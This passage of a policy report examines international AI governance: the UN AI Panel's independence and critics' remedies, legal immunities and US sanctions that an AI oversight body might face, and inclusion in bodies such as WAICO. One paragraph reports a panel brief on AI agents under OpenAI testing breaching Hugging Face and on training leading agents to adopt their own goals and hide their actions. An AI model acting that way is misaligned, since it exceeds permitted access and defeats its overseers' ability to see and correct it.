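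Spain has been involved at nearly every stage. It helped steer the resolution through the Assembly, gave money, and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, held in Madrid in April 2026. Spain has publicly backed the panel's independence, and nothing suggests that it asked for anything in return. Still, the panel will find it awkward to depend on a few friendly governments. In June its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, briefed the Assembly, where member states had come to question him about his independence, among other things. He said the Madrid meeting had been productive and asked them to keep funding such meetings, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript.

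The choice of secretariat is odder, because the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates it even though negotiators were unwilling to give that office the job. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, and some lobby governments or interpret the rules to suit themselves. Negotiators therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative help, and they preferred to draw on a group of agencies that work on AI. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is the coordinator, and its staff handle logistics, communications and fundraising.

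The panel has tried to limit the harm to its independence. Three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft the preliminary report, and they answered to the panel on content. This is a sensible protection that covers the staff with the most influence over wording. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies, but it doesn't explain whom they answered to.

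The panel has real control over its agenda. Governments fixed the general subject, excluded military AI and tied the annual report to the date of the Global Dialogue, but the members chose their seven working groups and can publish shorter briefs on any topic they consider necessary. The text doesn't need any government's approval. Bengio told the Assembly that a single panel member could not block the report either. At the end of drafting, each member could read the whole report and refuse to endorse it, in which case the report would have recorded the disagreement and gone ahead, but nobody refused.

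| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | Proposal by Morse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau that governments elect | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them | The Secretary-General proposes names and a council of 40 states approves them |
| Who approves the main text | All governments, line by line, for the summary | The panel's own members | Two-thirds of the council |
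| Usual time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | One year |

Letting only the experts approve the report doesn't stop it from being watered down, because 40 experts who want to agree also drop the findings that divide them. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who is the other co-chair, admitted this when she told the Assembly that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Even so, scientists softening a sentence because the evidence is disputed is different from a government delegate deleting it because it embarrasses a minister.

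The UN panel's largest gap is in its rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, all member governments meet to decide how the experts handle conflicts of interest, take decisions and prepare reports. The negotiators of resolution 79/325 could not agree on such principles and, in Oweke's account, settled for a vague text to get the resolution passed. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore work out the rules as they go along, with 40 people who meet mostly online and mostly know little about UN procedure. Governments have no rulebook to exploit as a result, but outsiders who think the panel has behaved badly also cannot cite a rule against it.

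### What the critics want changed

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) came out a week after the report it criticizes. Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues work at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that first recommended such a panel. They say they have found no evidence of capture, which would mean that the panel serves those it is supposed to assess, but they object that readers have no way to check.

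Tucker and colleagues object to the missing details about donations and the lack of published declarations of interest for individual members. They also criticize the report's method. The report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments on their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. It gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues don't question these members' integrity, but they want to know how the panel chose its priorities.

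They propose five remedies:

1. Publish a method for reaching conclusions, including how the panel chooses its priorities and what counts as consensus.
2. Publish a record of how the panel prepares its reports, with summaries of meetings, the evidence it received and its replies to outside comments.
3. Present competing scientific views where experts disagree, and state how confident the panel is in each finding.
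4. Publish every member's interests and the size and conditions of every gift, and set up a permanent committee that can make members step aside when they have a conflict.
5. Pool the donations so that no country's money pays for a particular piece of work, and separate the scientific work from the UN technology office.

The panel could adopt the first three on its own, but the other two need help from member states and the UN. The fourth looks the most urgent and should also take the least work, because members must already disclose their interests to the UN. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual disclosure forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Each of the 60 experts on the EU's AI panel makes a public declaration, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific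 Panel of Independent Experts*. The EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) regulation also requires that panel to adopt rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members.

The second remedy could backfire if the panel applied it so literally that it published a full record of who said what. A government could then see whether its own citizen had defended a finding it disliked, and some members come from countries where that could be dangerous. Summaries without names would give readers most of what they need to know.

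As of early December 2026, the UN AI Panel does not appear to have published its rules of procedure or its members' declarations of interest. Its website has a few lines of biography for each member. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. If the declarations were public, readers could judge whether those ties mattered.

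### The panel's defence

The co-chairs answered some of these doubts before the report came out. At the June briefing, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest when many members had links to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa listed continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. She also said that everybody with a stake in AI would watch the panel closely, and that this interest was healthy and different from interference. These safeguards are reasonable, but they all operate inside the panel, and outsiders know about them mainly because she described them.

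The panel has a stronger case on independence from governments. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter the panel's findings or whether the panel set its own agenda. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN stated that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN review or approval.

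The brief that this press release announced is better evidence of the panel's independence than any statement. It examined the summer's breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel chose the subject itself and published within months, just before the Assembly's yearly gathering of world leaders. That would be very hard if governments had to approve each line. The drawback of this speed, as Oweke points out, is that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

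The brief also suggests that members from industry don't stop the panel from criticising AI companies. None of these members works for OpenAI, although Microsoft owns a large stake in it. A brief on a failure at Google DeepMind or Meta would be a harder test, and readers would want to know whether the member who works there had been recused.

The panel's other main defence is that, as the resolution requires, it does not recommend policy. Bengio told the Assembly that recommendations depend on values and preferences, which are for countries to settle in the Global Dialogue. If the panel made them, he said, it would be "very quickly politicized" and would find it hard to stick to the evidence. He was turning down a popular request. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries that Oweke used to represent, had asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, and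 China said separately that it hoped for practical ones. India and Switzerland wanted the panel to stay out of policy.

The panel may not be able to separate evidence from advice this neatly. Ressa ended one of her answers by urging governments to have the courage to act. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, published in Tech Policy Press, treats a Global AI Fund, which the UN would help to run, as the panel's own proposal. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that even the report's definition of AI is political. The definition describes systems that perceive, learn and act, but leaves out the people who design them. Salvaggio fears that laws based on it will also overlook those people. This seems a little harsh, since the report also traces most harm to decisions about design and deployment,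 as Salvaggio acknowledges. But a panel can't avoid every choice that helps one side of a political argument.

Refusing to make recommendations probably protects the panel, because a government has less reason to attack a report that contains no demands. An inspector who had to rule on the faulty clinic model would not have that protection.

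## What legal protection does such a body need?

Suppose the inspectors in the clinic case are about to publish their finding that the company kept selling the faulty model. The company could ask a judge in its home country to forbid publication, sue the lead inspector for defamation, or persuade the police to seize the inspectors' copies of its logs. International organisations have legal protections, called privileges and immunities, against such actions. The way governments create an AI body determines how soon it gets these protections and in which countries.

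### Treaty or resolution?

Governments can create a new organisation by writing a treaty, which takes effect once enough of them have ratified it. WAICO is being set up this way. An existing organisation can also create a new body within itself by passing a resolution, as the UN General Assembly did for its AI panel.

A body founded by treaty is more permanent, because its members usually can't close it by an ordinary vote, although each of them can leave. Unlike a General Assembly resolution, a treaty can also oblige states to do things, such as letting inspectors in. The main drawback is that treaties take time. The founding statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) opened for signature in January 2009 and took effect in July 2010. It left immunities to a separate agreement, the *Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2011),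 which was still a draft in December 2011 and would bind only the members that ratified it. Until members ratified it, the agency had to rely on whatever protection its host and other individual governments chose to give it.

Creating a body by resolution is quicker than negotiating a treaty, and the new body shares the legal status of its parent. The UN AI Panel had its members within six months. However, a later resolution can change or end such a body, as in 2006, when the UN replaced its Commission on Human Rights with a new council. Many still last, including the UN Environment Programme, which was created by resolution in 1972. The UN's industrial development organisation began the same way in 1966 and became a separate organisation under its own treaty in 1985. An AI body could likewise start with scientific assessment under a resolution and move to a treaty if governments later wanted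 it to inspect companies.

A body created by resolution inside the UN would also have the advantage of legal protection in both the United States and China from its first day, while a new treaty organisation would have to negotiate for that protection. Two conventions contain most of the standard protections. The first, from 1946, covers the UN itself, and both countries have joined it. The second, the United Nations' *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* (1947), covers organisations such as the World Health Organization, which have their own treaties but work with the UN. The United Nations lists 130 parties to the second convention, including China but not the United States, and even parties have to name each agency to which they will apply it.

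The network of national AI institutes has no legal existence separate from its members, so it can't sign a contract or hold a company's data in its own name. One of the institutes would have to hold any data, under its own country's laws.

### Why the body must be a legal person

Legal personality is a body's capacity to hold rights, make contracts and agreements, and bring claims in its own name. In the clinic case, the body would need it to sign an access agreement with the company, own the computers that store the logs, and sue if the company broke the agreement. The 1947 convention grants these capacities under national law. The question of whether an organisation can also bring a claim against a state was settled only after a UN official was murdered.

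In September 1948 a Jewish militant group killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's Swedish mediator, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, which was not yet a member, but the UN Charter didn't say whether the organisation could make such a claim. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, for an advisory opinion.

In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court reasoned that member states must have meant the UN to be a legal person, although not a state, because they had given it tasks it could not carry out without rights of its own and the ability to act separately from them. By the same reasoning, the UN needed the right to claim compensation for an injured agent, since an agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might not be independent of it. The judges agreed unanimously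 that the UN could claim for its own losses and voted 11 to 4 that it could also claim for the harm to the victim, and Israel paid compensation in 1950.

This reasoning would give an AI body only limited protection. The court derived the UN's implied rights from the tasks its members had given it, so a panel whose task is to write reports couldn't claim an implied right to inspect data centres. The court also held that Israel had to recognise the UN's personality because some fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had created the organisation. An AI organisation with a dozen members couldn't rely on that argument. If neither the United States nor China joined, either could refuse to recognise it as a legal person.

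### What the protections cover

The basic protection is immunity from suit. Under the 1947 convention, an agency and its property are immune from "every form of legal process" unless the agency expressly waives that immunity. A judge in a country bound by the convention would have to dismiss the company's request to stop the report. A subpoena is also legal process, so the families couldn't use one to get the company's logs from the inspectors, even if the logs would help them sue the company.

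The agency's premises and archives are also inviolable, so police can't enter or search them without permission. The protection for archives covers all documents the agency holds, including those that belong to somebody else. While the inspectors had the company's logs, neither a competitor's lawyers nor the police could lawfully take them.

It is less certain that a copy of an AI model counts as a document. IRENA's draft added electronic communications to the 1947 clause on communications, which mentions telegrams and "telephotos", but left the archives clause unchanged. The founders of an AI body would do better to name data, software and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

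An AI oversight body should also consider where to store its data. An international agency's legal immunity covers its property wherever it is and whoever holds it, but a commercial cloud provider might obey an order from its own government before anyone raised the immunity. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. Estonia addressed a similar concern in 2017 through an agreement with Luxembourg that gives Estonian backup servers there embassy-like protection. An AI body could run its own servers under an agreement of this kind, but immunity would not keep out hackers, so companies would also want technical safeguards.

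Staff are immune from legal action for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. An inspector who described a company's testing methods in an official report couldn't be prosecuted for revealing trade secrets. She could be prosecuted for selling the company's model to a competitor, because that isn't part of her job. The immunity also applies in an official's own country, so an American inspector could criticise an American company in her reports without facing legal action in the United States. Government delegates to the body's meetings don't have this protection against their own governments.

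If a government accuses an inspector of spying, the 1947 convention first requires the state and the agency to consult. If they can't agree whether anybody has abused an immunity, the dispute goes to the ICJ, and the state may withhold the immunity if the court finds an abuse. China has a reservation to the clause that sends disputes to the ICJ, as do several other states. IRENA's arrangement might work better for an AI body. It sends such disputes to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two choose the third.

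### Experts who are not staff

Scientists who work for a body part-time usually count as "experts on mission" rather than staff. Under the 1946 convention they are immune from legal action over what they say and do officially, and governments may not arrest them during a mission or seize their papers. In most other ways they have less protection than staff. They get only what they need to work independently, without the tax exemptions or the privileges for family members. The members of the UN AI Panel probably fall into this category.

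The standard clauses of the 1947 convention don't give experts these immunities, so agencies that wanted them had to add them in annexes. IRENA put them in the main text of its draft. An AI agency that borrowed its evaluators from universities would need to do one or the other.

The ICJ has twice had to decide how far the status extends. In the 1980s a UN human-rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian lawyer, to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania's communist government kept him from travelling to Geneva to present it and said he was ill. It argued that the convention did not protect an expert in the country where he lived. The court unanimously rejected this argument in its *Mazilu* opinion of December 1989. It held that an expert's status depends on the task the UN has given him, so it protects him even in his own country and against his own government. A revolution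 overthrew the Romanian government a week later, before it was clear whether it would comply.

The second case is closer to what an AI evaluator might face. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's expert on the independence of judges. In 1995 he told a legal magazine that business interests seemed to be influencing some Malaysian courts. Companies sued him for defamation, demanding tens of millions of dollars. The UN Secretary-General certified that he had been speaking as a UN expert, but the Malaysian courts did not treat his certification as conclusive.

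In its 1999 *Cumaraswamy* opinion, the ICJ held that Cumaraswamy was immune. National courts must consider immunity at the start of a case, and they may set aside the Secretary-General's view only for the most compelling reasons. A scientist serving on an AI body who told a newspaper that a company's model was unsafe could rely on the same rule if the interview was part of their work for the body. But Cumaraswamy had to defend himself for more than two years before the ICJ gave its opinion, so an AI body should promise to pay its experts' legal costs.

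None of this covers an employee who secretly gives the inspectors her company's internal test results. She is neither an official nor an expert of the body, so whether her employer can sack or sue her depends on her country's whistle-blower law. These laws often protect people only if they report to particular recipients. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but it doesn't mention international bodies. The inviolability of archives would help the employee a little, because her government couldn't lawfully search the body's files for her name, though it could still search her phone.

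### The host country and waiver

An organisation also signs a headquarters agreement with its host country. The agreement sets out how the general protections apply in practice, including who may enter the building and with whose permission, which staff have diplomatic status, and whether the host must admit people it would otherwise refuse. For an AI body, it should also cover imported computer equipment and guarantee visas for staff, experts and delegates from every member.

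A host country that is free to refuse visas can decide who attends the body's meetings. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva so he could speak. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide, was due to hold its 2026 annual meeting at UN headquarters. Pressure from the US government forced it to move the meeting to the Netherlands, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026).

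All these immunities belong to the organisation, which can waive them. The 1947 convention gives an agency the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. If an inspector took a bribe to clear the faulty model, the body should let a court try her. The weakness is that the agency itself judges whether a waiver would harm it. IRENA's draft at least divides the decision between the director-general, who decides for staff, and the member states, who decide for the director-general and for the agency as a whole.

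### How an American court narrowed immunity

In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organisations that the president designates the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. For decades, many American courts took this to mean the almost complete immunity that foreign governments had in 1945.

*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) narrowed the immunity of international organisations in US courts. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in the Indian state of Gujarat. Budha Ismail Jam and other local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington, where it has its headquarters, saying the plant had polluted their land and water. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that international organisations have the same immunity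 that foreign governments have today. Since 1976, foreign governments have had no immunity from many lawsuits over commercial activity in the United States.

The Gujarat villagers still lost. Lower courts found that their complaint was really about conduct in India, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. But the Supreme Court's earlier ruling would matter to an organisation that tested AI models in California. If it charged developers a fee or rented computing power, a court might call this commercial and let a lawsuit proceed. The Supreme Court said the 1945 act sets only a default level of immunity, which an organisation's founding agreement can change. Founders who want full immunity for testing should therefore write it into the treaty, though it would apply in the United States only if the country joined. The act also lets the president withdraw an organisation's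 immunities, so a body that relied on the act alone could lose them whenever the president chose.

### What sanctions do that immunity cannot stop

A government can seriously harm an oversight body by making it illegal for others to do business with the body or its staff, even if it never sues the body or searches its offices.

The United States has used sanctions against the ICC since February 2025. It is not a member, and it rejects the court's claim to jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on members' territory. President Trump's executive order treats any ICC effort to investigate or prosecute people the order protects as "an unusual and extraordinary threat" to the United States, according to the *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* issued by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. The government first sanctioned individuals, including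 the prosecutor, his deputies and several judges. It added the court's president in August 2026. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself, according to *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026).

When the Treasury sanctioned a group of people in June 2025, it gave others about a month to wind down their dealings with them. OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025) required any payment to a sanctioned person during that time to go into a blocked account in the United States. The effects reached well beyond American banks. *Stängda konton* (Andersen, 2026) describes blocked credit cards, frozen accounts and cancelled services among the court's judges and prosecutors.

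The US sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court will cut it off from American financial services, technology companies and even the use of dollars, according to Quell (2026), in *'Piece by piece'*. American companies have six months to end their business with the court. The measures take effect on 7 April 2027. Member states were discussing at the end of November how to delay or soften them, van den Berg (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. Diplomats expected no agreement on reforms that might satisfy the United States.

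Immunity can't stop sanctions because it restrains courts and officials who act against the organisation, while a sanction is an order to third parties. A bank that closes a judge's account hasn't sued her or searched her office. The 1947 convention lets agencies hold money and run accounts "without being restricted by financial controls", but it protects only UN agencies, binds only the states that have joined, and doesn't require any particular bank to accept a customer.

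Being part of the UN may not be enough protection either. In 2025 the United States also sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN's expert on human rights in the Palestinian territories, whose position resembles Cumaraswamy's. A judge blocked those sanctions in May 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!'* (2026). In June an appeals court let the government restore them while her family's lawsuit continued, according to Israel National News' *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese* (2026).

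Opponents of the sanctions have had some success with American free-speech law. On 23 November a federal judge ruled that the government may not punish Americans for giving the ICC evidence of Israeli war crimes or for sharing information with Albanese. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued (Hurowitz, 2026, *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*). An American engineer who wanted to help a sanctioned AI body might be able to use the same argument, but the ruling doesn't restore anyone's bank account. Three ICC judges have filed their own suit, which also challenges the executive order itself and was still pending in October (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

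The EU could also try to protect the ICC with its "blocking statute", a law that can forbid European companies to obey foreign sanctions. Reboul wants the European Commission to apply it to the US sanctions before the wind-down period ends, and Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". When the EU used the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the American market. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, has also been looking for a way to keep the court's payments going, which its foreign minister calls "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

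An AI evaluator would be more exposed to US sanctions than a court would. Judges can work with paper files and European software if they have to, but an evaluator needs access to the models, and American companies make many of the most capable ones. Sanctions like those on the ICC could make it illegal for these companies to give it access. The body could reduce the damage by keeping reserves in several currencies, banking outside the United States and owning its computers, but it couldn't replace the models.

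So far the United States has used these measures against a court and a UN expert who dealt with war crimes, and an AI body might never provoke them. But an evaluator who knows she could lose her bank account over a finding may soften it even if nobody threatens her.

### Who compensates the people a body harms?

Immunity can also protect an organisation that has caused serious harm. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers, whose sewage had almost certainly contaminated a river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and made some 800,000 ill. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to hear claims, but nobody set it up. When victims asked the UN for compensation, it refused to consider their claims, saying in 2013 that doing so would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

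The victims then sued in New York. They argued that the 1946 convention obliges the UN to provide a way of settling private claims, and that the UN lost its immunity by failing to do so. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected this argument, holding that the convention doesn't make immunity depend on that duty. Later that year the UN apologised and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims. Donors provided only a small part of the money.

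An AI body could do comparable harm. Its inspectors might test the corrected clinic model and wrongly declare it safe, or they might let patients' records leak. The immunity that had protected them from the company would then also apply to claims by the families.

The organisation can waive immunity, as defenders of immunity usually point out. This works well enough for a corrupt official, whom the organisation may be glad to hand over, but badly when the organisation itself would have to pay, as the Haiti case shows.

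Internal tribunals work better for staff, though the families of the children could not use them. The UN has had a two-level system of employment tribunals since 2009, and dozens of other organisations use the tribunal of the International Labour Organization. An inspector sacked by her director for an unwelcome finding could bring a case there, which would also help protect her independence.

The remaining option is a claims procedure. The 1947 convention requires each agency to provide some means of settling disputes "of a private character", and the UN has long paid for traffic accidents and damaged property this way. In 1965 it also agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million for harm to Belgians during its operation in the Congo. But the organisation itself decides which claims are private. Internal reviews can also lack force. The International Finance Corporation's own watchdog criticised its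 handling of the Gujarat loan but could not award the villagers compensation.

The founders of an AI body could avoid much of this by writing the claims procedure into the treaty. They would need to specify which claims are allowed, let independent arbitrators make binding awards, and set money aside before the first inspection. They would also have to cap the awards, because a company whose model leaked might claim billions and bankrupt the body.

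Such a procedure could make the immunity easier to defend in court. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights said that an important factor in deciding whether an organisation's immunity is acceptable is whether people have a reasonable alternative to a national court. European judges may therefore be more willing to dismiss a company's lawsuit against the inspectors if the company can take its complaint to an arbitrator.

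## What makes a body inclusive, and what does wide membership cost?

In its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent international AI initiatives, such as the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. It found that seven countries took part in all seven and 118 took part in none.

Only the G7's seven member countries could have belonged to all of the initiatives, because one was a ministers' statement by that group of rich democracies. This makes the first number less striking. The 118 deserve more attention because they make up about 60% of the UN's members, and they would very likely have included the country with the rural clinics.

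Since then, it has become much easier for a country to join an international AI initiative. Every UN member can attend the Global Dialogue, and WAICO had 38 founding members by November 2026, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Of the 37 founding members on one list, 28 had belonged to none of the seven initiatives in 2024. But the count shows only who signed or took part, not whether a country could influence anything or got anything in return.

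### Four kinds of inclusion

People use "inclusion" to mean at least four things: the right to join, a seat where decisions are made, the means to use that seat, and a share of the benefits.

The right to join is the easiest to grant, since a founder only has to write that membership is open. It would still help the health minister a little, because her delegation could raise the overdoses at a meeting and the company's home government could hardly object that the matter did not concern her.

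Joining a body doesn't guarantee a say in its decisions. Members of the World Trade Organization decide by consensus, but in the 1990s a few dozen delegations often settled the hard questions in private "green room" meetings. At the Seattle conference in 1999, African ministers complained publicly that the organisers had shut them out, and said they would not join a consensus on the result. The conference collapsed, though partly for other reasons. An AI body could have a hundred members and still leave its testing methods to a committee of the six countries with the best laboratories. That might be sensible if the other members can see what the committee does and send its proposals back.

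A country also needs staff, expertise and money to use its seat. Two delegates can't follow five working groups that meet at the same time, and a ministry with no AI engineers can't tell whether a proposed test would catch errors in the country's language. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led group with foreign contributors, lists differences in countries' capacity to govern AI among the obstacles to cooperation.

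Older organisations have found ways to make it somewhat easier for poorer countries to participate. Since 2001 the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva has given developing countries cheap legal help in trade disputes. A trust fund helps poorer countries take part in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards. An AI body could pay for poorer countries to send people who understand model testing, which would cost very little compared with the testing itself.

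The last kind of inclusion is a share of what the body produces. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratory network. Its government objected that companies used the samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later, the organisation's members agreed on a framework under which vaccine makers promise to set aside part of their production in a pandemic. An AI body that collected incident reports could face the same complaint. If the clinics report the faulty model and only hospitals in rich countries get the corrected version, other clinics have less reason to report faults.

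### What governments asked for in Geneva

The Global Dialogue does best on the first kind of inclusion. Its first session drew 163 delegations, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The United States took part at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

Before the session, the organisers spent six months consulting governments and others, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and regulate AI.

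Governments had good reason to choose capacity-building. Most have no frontier developer to regulate, and many have too few trained officials to regulate the products they import. The minister might also have ranked capacity-building first, since she can't check a model's safety without people who know how to test it. So the two priorities overlap more than they appear to in the ranking.

The ranking is also weak evidence of what the world wants, because 1,500 submissions from people and organisations that chose to take part can't represent the views of billions. But the difference between the groups matters for the design of a body. If only governments set the agenda, the body will probably spend more of its money on training and less on testing frontier AI than campaigners and researchers would like. Giving those groups a formal say might shift it towards safety, but some governments would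 complain that unelected organisations had overruled them.

Participants in the July forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed about how much the session achieved. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of developing countries to shape the direction of global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue makes no binding decisions, so a seat there gives a country no vote on what companies must do.

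### What WAICO's members have agreed to

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at an AI conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there a year later. They included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

Eight more countries soon followed: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Speakers at the July forum said that WAICO had few African participants, but ten of the original 29 signatories were African.

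The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every EU member are missing from the list. The absentees aren't all Western or rich, since India, Singapore, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia are missing too. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the July conference. China is the only listed member with companies near the frontier of AI.

SESEC cites a Chinese research centre's estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40% on current figures, and more than two-fifths of the people in the member countries live in China.

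The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to all with people at the centre, expanding cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, closing the gap in access to AI, and addressing AI's risks together. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and encouraging open-source AI, which others can download and adapt. None of these purposes or tasks lets WAICO inspect a company or order it to withdraw a model.

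All members sit on a Council, which makes the decisions that a Secretariat carries out. The Council can decide only if at least two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes could pass a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras puts this at 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds.) With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could be enough if all 26 voted. In either case, a minority of the members could decide for the whole organisation.

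WAICO needs only three ratifications, so it could start work with three members. Magliveras warns that two members would then be enough for a meeting and that a single vote could carry a decision. A single vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds.

The low threshold prevents a reluctant parliament from holding up the start for years, but it could also let the first few members decide a lot before the others have a vote. The agreement leaves the financial regulations and the powers of the Council's chairperson for later, and China, which has already ratified, would help decide both.

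Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into contribution classes, with a separate class for the least developed. The Council may also consider how much a country can afford. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve each contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes the dues it has incurred.

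Many members probably joined for the fourth kind of inclusion. Ethiopia's technology ministry described joining as a sign of its commitment to AI, "digital transformation and international technology cooperation", in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). At the conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and 30 nations a Chinese weather-warning system, according to Caixin Global. If the 134 countries in the UN's main developing-country bloc shared the training places equally, each would get about seven a year, which could matter to a small ministry but would hardly be enough to create a national AI industry.

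### A comparison of fifteen institutions

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how WAICO differs from what already existed. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing, so they based WAICO's scores on China's announcements.

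The study covers 15 prominent institutions and documents, chosen to represent Western and like-minded countries, the UN system, regional groups of developing countries, and China. Each got a score from 0 to 1 for how open its membership was, and up to five points for formal structure, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

The researchers then read each founding text and scored how strongly it emphasised certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They combined five of these scores into one index:

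orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that stressed only rights and safety would score −2, and one that stressed only the other three would score +3. These are some of the results:

| Institution or document | Breadth of membership | Orientation | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
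| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN AI Panel and Global Dialogue | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine membership open to any state, no test of political values, and a focus on development. The only similar initiative is China's from 2023, a declaration that WAICO is meant to turn into an organisation.

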